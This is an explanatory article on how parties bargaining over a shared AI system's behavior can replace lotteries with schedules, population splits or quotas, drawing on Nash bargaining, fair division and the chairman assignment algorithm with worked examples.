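# Schedules and population splits in place of lotteries when parties bargain over AI behavior

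## Why bargains over AI behavior lead to lotteries, and what can replace them

Parties that want different things from an AI system often have to share it. Two regional governments may use the same system to allocate medical staff, or a company, its users and a regulator may all have a say in what one assistant does. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies the agreements such parties could reasonably reach. When there is a short list of candidate behaviors, the theory often leads to a lottery, a random draw with agreed probabilities that decides which behavior the system adopts. The parties can often get the same average result without chance by taking turns, or by dividing up the people or decisions the system affects.

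### Policies, parties and payoffs

A policy is a rule for how an AI system behaves in every situation. A party is a person, group or state with a stake in that behavior and a say in the bargain. A policy's payoff for a party is a number that measures how good the policy is by that party's own standards. The disagreement point is what each party gets if the talks fail.

Suppose two parties bargain over two policies. Policy A is worth 10 to party 1 and nothing to party 2, written (10, 0). Policy B is worth (0, 10). Disagreement is worth (2, 0) because party 1 can fall back on an older system that is worth 2 to it, while party 2 has no fallback.

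Neither policy works as a bargain. Party 1 would refuse B because it would be worse off than with no deal, and party 2 gains nothing by agreeing to A. Either policy would produce 10 units of benefit in total, compared with only 2 if the parties disagree, but they have no compromise between A and B to choose.

A lottery makes intermediate expected payoffs possible. If it picks A with probability p and B otherwise, party 1 can expect 10p and party 2 can expect 10(1 − p). As p rises from 0 to 1, the pair of expected payoffs moves along the straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and both parties do better than disagreement when p is strictly between 0.2 and 1. With three or more policies, the reachable combinations usually fill a polygon whose corners are payoffs of single policies. Mathematicians call the set of all combinations reachable by averaging the available policies' payoffs the convex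 hull of those payoffs.

The idea dates from the start of formal bargaining theory. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, took the set of possible bargains to be convex because the parties can always agree to randomize between any two available bargains. He noted that a fair bargain might therefore be an agreement to let chance decide who gains. Convexity depends on a payoff measure Nash took from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in which a party's payoff from a gamble equals the average of its payoffs from the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Such a party is indifferent between a sure payoff of 5 and an even chance of 10 or nothing.

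Some bargains don't need a lottery. If somebody could write a policy C worth (6, 6) to the parties, it would lie outside the line between A and B, and they should adopt it. A compromise worth (3, 3) would be worse for both of them than a lottery that gives A a probability of 0.6. Nash's worked example ends without any randomizing. Two people, Bill and Jack, barter nine small goods, each of which can end up with either of them, so there are 512 possible allocations. The best bargain is one definite swap (Bill's book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife). A list of AI policies is likely to be much shorter, with wide gaps between the options, because someone has to build and check each policy.

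With n parties, a lottery over at most n policies is enough to reach any efficient point of the convex hull, so two parties need to mix at most two policies.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The line between A and B holds infinitely many possible bargains, and the parties still have to pick one. Write u₁ and u₂ for the two parties' payoffs under a bargain and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the point of the convex hull, among those that leave neither party below its disagreement payoff, that maximizes

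(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

With more parties, the product has more factors. In the running example, the quantity to maximize is (10p − 2) × 10(1 − p) = −100p² + 120p − 20, which peaks at p = 0.6. The lottery therefore picks policy A with a probability of 60 per cent and policy B with a probability of 40 per cent. The expected payoffs are (6, 4), so each party gains 4 over disagreement.

Nash derived the product from four conditions that a fair bargain should meet. The parties should not settle for a bargain if another one is better for both. If the situation is symmetric between them, they should gain equally. If they would choose some bargain from a large set, they should still choose it after other bargains are removed. And the units used to measure each party's payoffs should not affect which bargain they choose.

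The proof is short and can be shown with the example. Subtracting the disagreement payoffs moves the best point to (4, 4), and dividing both scales by four moves it to (1, 1). No reachable point now has coordinates that sum to more than 2, so all the reachable points fit inside a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line where the coordinates sum to 2. If the parties could choose any point in the square, symmetry and efficiency would require them to choose (1, 1). That point was already in the original, smaller set, so removing the rest of the square doesn't change their choice.

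*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares the Nash rule with two alternatives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could possibly have made, and the egalitarian solution maximizes the smallest gain. In the running example all three give (6, 4), because each party could gain at most 8 from a deal the other would accept. The results differ when the parties have different attitudes to risk. Suppose two parties divide a pie, and one values a share x at x while the other, who is risk-averse, values the remainder at √(1 − x). The Nash rule gives the risk-neutral party two thirds of the pie, and the other two rules give it about 62 per cent. A designer who adopts the Nash rule should know that it gives a cautious party a smaller share than the other two would. The rest of the work on schedules and splits does not depend on which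 rule is chosen, since it starts from whatever shares the parties have agreed.

The best p depends on the disagreement point. If party 1 lost its fallback, the disagreement payoffs would be (0, 0), the best p would drop to 0.5 and the expected payoffs would be (5, 5). A party therefore has a reason to exaggerate its fallback, which gives an auditor reason to ask where the number came from.

### Where the lotteries appear in AI research

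Randomness doesn't help a system with a single objective, because the value of a random choice between two actions is an average of their values, and an average cannot exceed the better of them. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) restates this standard result and shows how it fails when there are several objectives. The paper uses the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of sequential choice, which consists of a set of situations, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what comes next.

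In an example credited to earlier work, a system goes left or right at the first step, and that choice determines everything that follows. Going left imposes a total cost of γ/(1 − γ) on the first objective and none on the second, and going right does the reverse. Here γ is the discount factor, the value today of one unit due a step later. With γ = 0.9, the two possible results are (9, 0) and (0, 9). A fair coin gives expected costs of (4.5, 4.5). No deterministic policy attains this result, and no other policy improves on it for both objectives. This is the running example with costs in place of benefits. Because the system never returns to the fork, a schedule could not replace the coin within a single run.

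*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies the general problem of parties who share one environment but assign different rewards to what happens in it. Its central tool is the state-action occupancy measure, a table that lists, for each situation and action, the fraction of steps in a very long run of a policy on which the system was in that situation and took that action. The fractions add up to one. A party's average payoff is the sum of these fractions, each weighted by the reward the party assigns to that entry. The set of all tables that policies can produce is convex, so the average of any two such tables is also produced by some policy, though that policy may act at random.

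The parties should average the tables, not the policies' action probabilities. If policy A in a delivery system turns north at both of two junctions and policy B turns south at both, tossing a fresh coin at each junction would send half of the trips to places that neither party wanted. Averaging the tables avoids this because only A's trips reach the northern second junction, so the combined policy always turns north there. Mandal and Gan (2023) make the same point in general terms in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, since a policy's value is not a linear function of its action probabilities. The parties are bargaining over whole policies, so whatever replaces the lottery has to keep those policies whole.

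Adding up the rewards is a poor way for the parties to choose among all these tables. In the running example the sum is 10 for every p, so it gives no guidance. If party 1 restated its payoffs in units half the size, so that A gave it 20, the sum would be largest when A is always chosen. Alamdari and colleagues observe that one can often infer what a party wants from its behavior, but never the scale of its rewards, so they look for rules that ignore scale. One such rule, quantile fairness, scores a policy for each party by the fraction of all possible policies that the party likes no better. They prove that, for any number of parties, some policy scores at least 1/e, about 37 per cent, for every party at once.

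A simple conflict of interests shows that no better bound is possible in general. Suppose there is a single situation with as many actions as parties, and each party wants only its own action. The policy that reaches the bound is then an even lottery over the actions. For two parties, the bound is one half.

They also tested the rules in a simulation in which an inspector can monitor one of five warehouses at a time and the parties care about different warehouses. With five parties, one for each warehouse, the policy that maximized the sum of rewards almost ignored one party. Its Gini index, a standard measure of inequality where 0 is perfect equality, was 0.44, compared with 0.02 for the policy that maximized the quantile guarantee. The simulation deliberately gave the parties rewards on very different scales, which is a problem for any rule that adds them up, but parties who report their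 own payoffs would create the same problem.

Mandal and Gan also arrive at a version of Nash's product, starting from four conditions for a fair measure of policies. They show that if each situation offers at least four actions, only the product of the parties' values, or a measure that ranks policies in the same order, meets all four. This product, which the literature calls Nash welfare, has no disagreement point. In the running example it would give 0.5 instead of 0.6. Alamdari and colleagues object that it still depends on how the parties state their payoffs. This is true of the plain product, since adding a constant to one party's payoffs can change which policy wins. The objection doesn't apply to the bargaining version, because the same constant is added to the disagreement payoff and cancels.

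*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) also uses a lottery, in this case to guide a language model that writes a statement on behalf of people who disagree. A separate language model represents each person, and the probability it assigns to a complete statement serves as that person's payoff. Blair and Larson compute the lottery over complete statements that maximizes Nash welfare, then convert it into a rule for writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Among the statements that begin with the text written so far, the rule finds the share of the lottery's probability that belongs to those continuing with a given token, and it picks that token with that probability. Suppose that 70 per cent of the lottery's probability is on statements that begin "Build the park" and 60 per cent is on statements that begin "Build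 the park now". Once the system has written "Build the park", it continues with "now" six times in seven.

The resulting policy lies in the ex ante core. No group of people could allocate its proportional share of the probability to statements of its own choosing and make one member better off without making another worse off. Blair and Larson confirmed this on a toy tree of 81 possible statements, where groups could improve on both a uniform lottery and the single statement with the highest total payoff. The guarantee applies to the lottery, not to the statement drawn from it. For users who need a single statement, Blair and Larson offer a separate search that maximizes the payoff of the least satisfied person. Their payoff measure puts long statements at a disadvantage, whatever people think of them, because a statement's probability shrinks with every token.

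Voting methods are a third source of randomness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes *maximal lotteries*, the random choices among a model's responses that do best in majority comparisons with any alternative. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. Randomizing becomes necessary when majority preferences form a cycle, with the first response beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to whole policies. It is named for Nash's equilibrium concept, not his bargaining solution.

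Sometimes the parties don't require fairness, only that everyone's minimum be met. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study approval processes in which each stakeholder accepts or rejects a proposed deployment. In their example, three stakeholders with minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 face three options, each of which fails at least one of them. A mixture with weights of 25, 60 and 15 per cent yields 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, so everyone accepts. But if two stakeholders each insist that their own favorite run at least 60 per cent of the time, no mixture satisfies both, and they need to find new options. Choo and colleagues mention a mixture that engineers already use, which sends 90 per cent of traffic to a strong but riskier model and 10 per cent to a sturdier one. Over thousands of requests, the proportions of such a mixture are almost certain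 whether or not each request is assigned at random, which makes it close to a substitute for the lottery.

### The policies on the list

Bargaining over a policy makes sense only if the policy is safe to run, so from here on we assume that someone has checked each policy on the list individually. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a demanding check with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world outside it, and how uncertain that description is. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable in terms of the world model, for example by capping the probability of some kind of harm. In the paper's ideal case, collective deliberation settles the risk criteria behind the specification. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it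 does not. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a policy proven to meet the specification will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for ε = 0.001 and n = 100. Engineers already write such specifications for aircraft controllers, but they are much harder to write for a chatbot. Checking policies A and B separately also does not check the switch between them.

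The first author had earlier linked verified policies directly to lotteries in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, written under the name davidad. He sketched a "bargaining solver" that would work out what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and select a bargain that no other could improve on for everybody. Any randomness would come from a public source that outsiders can verify. He has since marked the draft as largely outdated. Its successor is a research programme at ARIA, a British funding agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders with irreconcilable differences among the problems the agency wants people to work on.

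### Three substitutes for the draw

A single draw in the running example gives one party 10 and the other nothing, whatever the odds were. The parties can avoid the draw by treating 0.6 as policy A's agreed share of anything they can count, such as months, rather than as a probability. If A runs for six months out of ten and B for four, and a month of either policy is worth the same whenever it comes, party 1 gets 60 units over the ten months and party 2 gets 40. Their monthly averages are 6 and 4, the same as the lottery's expected payoffs.

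The match is exact only if benefits add up in this way. Payoffs that the parties stated with gambles in mind may also need a second look, since a party can dislike risk without minding alternation at all. With those provisos, three arrangements can take the lottery's place:

- Time-sharing runs different policies in different periods according to a fixed schedule, and so averages over dates. Policy A runs in six slots out of ten, a slot being one period during which a single policy runs.
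- Population splitting runs different policies at the same time for different regions or user groups, and so averages over people. Policy A serves 60 per cent of them and B serves the rest.
- A quota scheme guarantees each party a set number of favorable outcomes over a series of decisions, and so averages over decisions. Party 1 gets its way in six cases out of ten and party 2 in four.

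## Deciding whether to replace the lottery

A single draw is quick to run and easy to check. A timetable, a population split or a quota takes more work, so the parties should know what they would gain from it. The gain depends on whether they care about their chances in the draw or the outcome they actually get, and on how much a party benefits from a policy that runs only part of the time.

### Fairness before and after the draw

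Ex ante fairness is judged by the chances each party has before the draw, and ex post fairness by what each party receives after it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) apply the same terms to judgements about social welfare. The ex ante criterion respects preferences that everyone shares before the uncertainty is resolved, and the ex post criterion respects those that everyone shares afterwards.

In the running example, the lottery looks fair beforehand because each party expects to gain 4 over disagreement, but it looks much worse after a single draw. With probability 0.4, policy B runs and party 1 gets 0, which is below its fallback of 2. Otherwise, policy A runs and party 2 gets 0.

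A schedule that gives A six months out of ten delivers averages of 6 and 4 for certain, so each party gets the average it expected. The parties can still argue about whether 6 and 4 is the right division, but nobody has to explain to a loser why it got nothing, as they would after a fair lottery. However, the schedule is fair only over the whole period, because after the first month one party has had 10 and the other has had nothing.

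### What a well-designed draw can achieve

Some lotteries are less harsh than a single draw for everything. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, ask how much fairness a lottery can guarantee after the draw while staying exactly fair before it. They study indivisible goods, which are a reasonable model of the slots in a schedule if only one policy can run in each. In their model, a party's value for a set of goods is the sum of its values for the individual goods.

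Freeman and colleagues' main standard is envy-freeness, which holds if no party would prefer another's goods to its own. Giving everything to one party chosen at random is envy-free ex ante, because all parties have the same chances, but after the draw the others envy the winner. Some envy is unavoidable when two parties want the same slot, so they adopt a weaker standard for the outcome, envy-freeness up to one good, which requires any remaining envy to disappear once one good is removed from the envied party's set.

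A lottery can provably be envy-free ex ante while every outcome it might produce is envy-free up to one good. One procedure that achieves this works in rounds. In each round, every party "eats" its favorite remaining good at the same speed, moving on to the next when a good runs out, until it has eaten one good's worth in total. The fractions eaten then serve as probabilities for drawing one whole good for each party, and the next round starts with the goods that are left.

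Suppose two regional governments are dividing four months. The first ranks them January, February, March, April, and the second ranks them January, March, February, April. In the first round, each eats half of January. The first region then eats half of February, and the second eats half of March. A fair coin toss decides whether the first region gets January and the second gets March, or the first gets February and the second gets January. In the first case, February and April remain, and both regions prefer February, so another coin toss decides who gets it. Chance affects which months each region gets, but every possible timetable gives each region two.

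The outcome is fair up to one good because a party likes what it receives in one round at least as much as anything still available in the next. It likes its first good at least as much as its rival's second, its second at least as much as its rival's third, and so on, so only the rival's first good can cause envy. When the slots are burdens instead of benefits, the procedure needs a small change to give the same guarantee.

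This protection is stronger when the slots are smaller. With ten one-month slots, it limits any party's envy to one month. If there is only one good, giving it to either party satisfies the standard, since nothing is left to envy once that good is removed, so the theorem does not protect a party that loses a one-off decision. The standard also treats the parties as equally entitled, so it does not directly fit the running example, where party 2 has agreed to fewer months than party 1.

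Efficiency is harder to add. Suppose North values the first of two slots at 1 and the second at 2, while South values them at 1 and 3. Fairness up to one good requires each region to get one slot. If North gets the second slot, it gets a value of 2 and South gets 1. But North would be just as happy with the first slot and half of the second, leaving South the other half, which South values at 1.5. Avoiding this waste requires giving North the first slot and South the second. North then gets 1 out of a possible 3, less than half, and a lottery can't correct this because no other timetable is both efficient and fair up to one good. Freeman and colleagues use this case to prove that no method can always combine a proportional share ex ante, envy-freeness up to one good ex post, and an outcome that no other division could improve on, even by splitting goods. They left open whether a milder efficiency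 condition, which considers only exchanges of whole goods, is compatible with the other two conditions.

The conflict between North and South disappears if the second slot can be divided. North could have the first slot and a quarter of the second, a share worth 1.5 to it, and South could have the other three quarters, worth 2.25 to it. Each region then gets at least half of its total, and no other division would be better for both. A designer who runs into this problem should therefore try shorter slots before giving up a fairness condition.

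If shorter slots are impossible, some fairness must be given up after the draw. Freeman and colleagues start from the division that maximizes the product of the parties' values and convert it into a lottery over whole goods. Before the draw, this lottery is envy-free and efficient. For North and South, the division is the one just described, so North always gets the first slot and has a 0.25 probability of also getting the second, which leaves South with nothing. That outcome still satisfies the weaker guarantee Freeman and colleagues prove, under which a party below its fair share would reach it with one more good, but one good is a lot to be missing when there are only two.

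Repeating a fair decision doesn't necessarily help either. If North and South face the same two slots every year and always apply the efficient rule, South gets the better slot every year. Freeman and colleagues show that envy can persist even when the parties pick slots one at a time and rotate the picking order. In a version of their example, the first party values three slots at 1.1, 1 and 0.6; the second values them at 0.6, 1.1 and 1; and the third at 1.1, 0.6 and 1. After they have used each of the six picking orders once, the first party has slots worth 5.5 to it, slightly more than a third of the value it places on all the slots, but it would value the second party's slots at 5.6. A gap this small may be tolerable, but an auditor should still compare what the parties received instead of assuming that rotation makes everyone equal.

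### What a share of time is worth

The claim that a schedule matches a lottery assumes that a party values half of a policy's benefit exactly half as much as the whole. Often the first units of a benefit matter more than later ones. A regional health service may value six months of well-placed medical staff at well over 60 per cent of what it would gain from ten months.

The running example shows the effect if its payoffs are amounts of benefit and a party's value is the square root of its average payoff over the ten months. An average of ten units is then worth 3.16, and an average of zero is worth 0. With a single draw, party 1 expects 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.90 and party 2 expects 0.4 × 3.16 = 1.26. With the schedule, party 1 gets √6 = 2.45 and party 2 gets √4 = 2.00. Both parties do better with the schedule, and party 2, which has the smaller share, gains more.

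A middle option is to hold a fresh draw every month with the same odds, so that good and bad months tend to cancel out.

| Arrangement over ten months | Expected value for party 1 | Expected value for party 2 | Chance that party 1 averages less than its fallback of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw for the whole period | 1.90 | 1.26 | 40% |
| A fresh draw each month | 2.43 | 1.95 | 0.2% |
| Six months of A and four of B | 2.45 | 2.00 | 0% |

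Most of the gain comes from making the decision more than once. The fixed schedule adds little to the expected values, though it makes the result certain. Under monthly draws, party 1 would get exactly its six months only about a quarter of the time. If writing and enforcing a schedule takes a lot of work, monthly draws may be good enough.

Diminishing value also affects the bargain. Party 1's fallback of 2 is now worth 1.41 to it, so it would reject any single draw that gave A a probability below about 0.45, but it would accept a schedule that gave A more than 20 per cent of the time. The Nash rule, applied to these new values, would give A about 68.5 per cent of the schedule instead of 60. Parties who discover that their payoffs behave like this should renegotiate the shares before drawing up a timetable.

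The order reverses when a policy is worth something only if it runs without interruption. Suppose policy A and policy B would each be worth 10 to its supporter if it ran for all ten months, and nothing otherwise. The schedule then gives both parties nothing, while the single draw still gives them expected payoffs of 6 and 4. Monthly draws would be almost as bad as the schedule.

Most real cases are probably less extreme. If a policy needs four consecutive months to produce its benefits, the parties can run A for six months and then B for four, and lose nothing. If it needs five, B's block is too short, but a cycle of twelve months of A and eight of B would work. The parties should find out how many consecutive months each policy needs before they decide that they need a lottery.

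Parties generally prefer the schedule when each extra unit of benefit is worth less to them than the last, and the lottery when each is worth more. As an example of the second case, Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, suggests that if being super-rich were vastly better than being comfortable, people might prefer an even chance of great wealth or destitution to a comfortable life. Saunders uses the example to criticize theories in which only a society's average welfare matters, because they imply that the gamble is acceptable.

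### Philosophical arguments about chance

The philosophical case for lotteries starts with goods that only one person can have. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets such a good, and compare this with giving it to the first person however the coin lands. Exactly one person gets the good either way, so someone who looks only at outcomes and counts the two people alike has no reason to prefer the toss. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". *Fairness and risk attitudes* explains that anyone who agrees must give up State Dominance, the principle that one plan can't be worse than another if its result is at least as good whatever happens. Diamond's defenders accept this because they think chances matter in themselves.

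Diamond's two options don't include sharing the good, but the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness does cover it. In passages that *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes, Broome holds that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. A lottery is then a substitute that gives each person a chance of the good instead of the good itself. By this standard, two parties with equal claims who can take turns for equal periods have no fairness-based reason to toss a coin.

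Broome's view also explains why fairness can't be the only aim, because leaving both parties with nothing would be perfectly fair but wasteful. People therefore draw lots when sharing is impossible.

Broome holds that when claims differ in strength, people should receive a divisible good in proportion to their claims, and a lottery for an indivisible good should set their chances in the same way. This may not justify the 0.6 and 0.4 in the running example, because party 1's larger share comes from its better fallback, which may have nothing to do with the strength of its claim. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood also object that Broome's theory depends on numbers for the strength of claims but gives no acceptable way to obtain them. Sharadin replies that the objection does not undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires. But a designer still needs actual numbers, and a schedule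 that uses the same shares as the lottery has the same problem.

Saunders likewise calls the lottery "second-best to getting the good". He wrote after Brighton and Hove council, in England, caused a public outcry by deciding to allocate school places by lottery. He thinks people were uneasy because they wanted every child to have the same education, not just a fair chance of a good school. His example of a good that people can share is a parking place, which two drivers can use on alternate days. Children can't practically change schools every other day, and surgeons can't move a transplanted organ back and forth between patients. Many decisions about AI behavior are more like the parking place, since a system can often run one policy this month and another the next.

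Saunders's main argument for lotteries is about bias, and it applies to schedules too. Allocating school places by distance, a seemingly neutral rule, favors wealthy parents because house prices rise near good schools. Random selection keeps wealth and personal connections out of the decision. Whoever writes a schedule for an AI system could give one party all the important months while keeping its share at 60 per cent. If policies differ by region, people who can afford to move can choose the policy that suits them. The parties can regain some of the lottery's protection by assigning slots by public draw, for example to decide who goes first.

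Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, helps explain why this kind of bias is hard to detect. He argues that a just way of allocating a scarce good among people with equally strong claims must be efficient, produce a fair outcome and treat people fairly, and that fair treatment shows only in the allocator's intentions. An auditor can't infer those intentions from a finished timetable and would need to know how it was made. A record of a public draw is better evidence of that than an official's assurance.

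Philosophers also disagree about what counts as a proper lottery. Saunders requires only that nobody has reason to think one result more likely than another, so a biased coin will do if the person calling doesn't know which way it is biased. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, sets a stricter condition, that the organizers must be able to tell the losers truthfully that the result could easily have gone the other way. The difference could matter for software because a computer usually calculates "random" numbers from a starting value, or seed, and a seed fixed long ago determines every result. If nobody knew the seed, the draw would satisfy Saunders, but it is less clear that it would satisfy Spiekermann. A seed taken from a public source of randomness after the parties have signed should satisfy both.

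A review of Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* suggests that drawing lots may be the right way to allocate a kidney and still be unfair to the loser, who could not reasonably have refused to enter the draw. A small region that depends on a shared AI system may be in a similar position, and it has more reason to insist on a schedule than a company with other suppliers does.

A lottery can also do better than the usual alternative, a majority vote. Saunders (2010), *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes a method in which everyone votes and one ballot, drawn at random, decides the outcome. An option's chance of winning therefore equals its share of the votes. Saunders thinks this matters most where the same minority would otherwise lose every vote. If 60 per cent of a system's users prefer policy A and 40 per cent prefer B, majority rule picks A every time. Random ballots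 would give B a 40 per cent chance each time, and a schedule would guarantee it four months in ten.

Saunders describes another option, an auction in which the winner pays the winning bid to the loser and so in effect buys the loser's half of the good. Two companies might settle a dispute over an AI system this way. Saunders objects that auctions favor the rich, since a poor patient may need an organ as badly as a rich one but be unable to match the bid. He also thinks it is not always clear that markets should allocate things people have a right to. A government that holds its share on behalf of its citizens may not feel free to sell it.

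### Objections to chance in planning

Engineers have their own reasons for avoiding random policies. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, see no reason to exclude random policies in most applications, but say they can be clearly undesirable or even unethical. For example, tossing a coin may be an inappropriate way to decide a patient's treatment. Fairley, Shone and colleagues (2026), in *New Modelling and Solution Frameworks for Multiple Objectives, Decomposability and Impulsivity*, concentrate on deterministic policies for scheduling maintenance. They expect decision-makers to find these policies more intuitive and easier to put into practice, and to want explanations, which are harder to give for a random policy.

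In the running example, no bargain is possible if the system can neither use chance nor vary its behavior over time. Taking turns makes a bargain possible without chance. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example from D. J. White in which a system repeatedly chooses between payoffs of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two is better for both parties than always choosing the third whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. At 0.9, alternation is worth 15.8 to the party that goes first and 14.2 to the other, compared with 10 each from always choosing (1, 1).

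A planner that keeps track of past results can also correct for them. Suppose it aims to make the smaller of two parties' totals as large as possible, and must choose between payoffs of (4, 4) and (0, 5). Roijers and colleagues show that the best choice depends on the totals so far. If they are (3, 3), the planner should choose (4, 4). If they are (5, 0), it should choose (0, 5), which brings both parties to 5. A lottery with fixed odds would not adjust for the first party's lead.

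The medical objection is harder to answer with a timetable. If a hospital's system follows policy A in July and policy B in August, a patient's treatment depends on the date of admission, which is no better a medical reason than a coin toss. Patients who hear about the timetable might also delay treatment to get the policy they prefer. If the two policies would treat the same patient differently, the designer should leave treatment out of the bargain and let the parties take turns over something else, such as how the hospital allocates its staff.

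### A checklist for the decision

A schedule is usually worth the trouble if the parties can answer yes to all five of these questions.

1. **Will the decision come up repeatedly?** If it arises only once, there are no turns to take. The parties could still split the population, but if the system must make one choice for everyone, they need a lottery, a payment or a new policy.

2. **Can the next policy undo what the last one did?** If party 1's policy closes a clinic in its first month, party 2's turn starts without the clinic. The parties should either forbid irreversible actions under both policies or settle those actions separately.

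3. **Is part of a policy's running time worth a fair part of its full value?** The parties should estimate what each policy is worth at its agreed share and find the shortest run that produces any benefit. If no affordable cycle gives both policies a long enough run, a single draw is better.

4. **Are the stakes similar from one period to the next?** Six months out of ten is a poor measure of party 1's share if an epidemic falls in the other four. Disagreement about the future makes this worse. Mongin and Pivato explain that the ex ante and ex post criteria can be held together under risk, where the probabilities are known, but not under uncertainty. Two governments might both welcome a timetable because each expects the epidemic to fall in its own months, and at least one of them will be wrong. The parties can reduce the problem by using short slots, or by agreeing in advance on who controls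 the system in an emergency.

5. **Will every party still be there when its turn comes?** A government may lose an election before its months arrive, and a party that has already had its turn may leave. If the parties can't make later turns secure, a draw for the whole period at least gives everyone a chance before anybody can walk away.

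## Turning agreed shares into a timetable

Parties that have agreed on shares, such as 60 per cent for policy A and 40 per cent for policy B, still need to decide which policy runs in each slot. Running A for six months and then B for four would match the shares by the end, but party 2 would get nothing for the first six months, and nothing at all if the agreement collapsed then. A better timetable keeps each policy close to its share throughout.

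Lag measures how closely a timetable follows the agreed shares. After t slots, a policy with share w is due w × t slots, and its lag is that number minus the slots it has had. A positive lag means the policy is behind, and a negative lag means it is ahead. The lags of all the policies add up to zero, because every extra slot one policy has had is a slot the others have missed. If A runs for the first six months, B's lag at the end of month six is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 slots.

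### The chairman assignment problem

No timetable can keep every lag at zero. After one slot of the running example, A is due 0.6 of a slot but has received either a whole slot or none. The goal is to assign one policy to each slot so that the largest lag at any date, whether ahead or behind, is as small as possible.

Mathematicians call this the chairman assignment problem. Robert Tijdeman described it in 1980 as the problem of a union of states that picks a chairman every year and wants each state's running total of chairmen to stay in proportion to its weight. Harald Niederreiter had posed it in 1972, and Berthé, Carton and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamical view of Tijdeman's solution of the chairman assignment problem*, trace what followed. Niederreiter proved that m policies can always keep their lags within m − 1 slots, and conjectured that one slot would be enough. Tijdeman proved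 the conjecture in 1973. In the same year H. G. Meijer found the exact value, which is

1 − 1/(2m − 2) slots.

The bound is 0.5 slots for two policies, 0.75 for three and about 0.94 for ten. It stays below one slot for any number of policies and any length of timetable. The 1973 proofs showed that a good timetable exists but gave no practical way to find one. Tijdeman supplied a fast algorithm in 1980.

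An example in *Weighted Chairman Assignment and Flow-Time Scheduling* (Liu and Reis, 2025) shows why a schedule for three policies can't always keep each one less than 0.75 of a slot ahead of or behind its share. In the first slot, policies P and Q each have a share of 1/4 and R has 1/2. In the second, P and Q have 1/2 each and R has nothing. If P or Q runs first, it is 0.75 of a slot ahead after that slot. If R runs first, P and Q are each due 0.75 of a slot by the end of the second, but only one of them can run in it, so the other ends up 0.75 behind. The shares in this example change between slots, but Tijdeman had already shown that no smaller bound holds for every set of constant shares either.

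When the lag is below one slot, a policy due 7.2 slots by some date has had either seven or eight, and a policy due a whole number of slots has had exactly that number. With shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, for example, every policy has had exactly its share after every sixth slot.

The result also shows that a lottery's proportions can be delivered without chance. In *Discrete Low-Discrepancy Sequences*, Angel, Holroyd and colleagues (2009) compared repeated independent draws with a fixed sequence and showed that the sequence can keep every outcome's count within one of its expected value at all times. They later added a note saying that Tijdeman had already proved this. Assigning the next slot in a timetable is also much like assigning one more seat in the US House of Representatives, and Berthé and colleagues point out the connection to the quota method that Michel Balinski and Peyton Young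 devised for dividing House seats among the states.

### The earliest-deadline algorithm

Tijdeman's algorithm fills the slots in order. The bound on lag is 1 − ε, where ε = 1/(2m − 2). For each slot, the designer does three things.

1. **Find the candidates.** Work out how many slots each policy will be due by the end of this slot, and subtract the slots it has already had. The policy is a candidate if the result is at least ε.
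2. **Find each candidate's deadline.** This is the first slot by whose end the policy's lag would reach 1 − ε if it did not run again.
3. **Run the candidate with the earliest deadline.** If two candidates tie, either will do.

Suppose three policies P, Q and R have shares of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. With m = 3, ε is 0.25 and the bound is 0.75. By the end of the first slot, P is due 0.5 of a slot, Q 0.33 and R 0.17, so only P and Q are candidates. P would reach the bound during slot 2 and Q during slot 3, so P has the earlier deadline and runs in the first slot. The table continues the calculation.

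| Slot | Candidates (deadlines) | Policy that runs | P's lag afterwards | Q's lag afterwards | R's lag afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P (2), Q (3) | P | −0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 2 | Q (3), R (5) | Q | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | P (4), R (5) | P | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Q (6), R (5) | R | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 5 | P (6), Q (6) | P | −0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 6 | Q (6) | Q | 0 | 0 | 0 |

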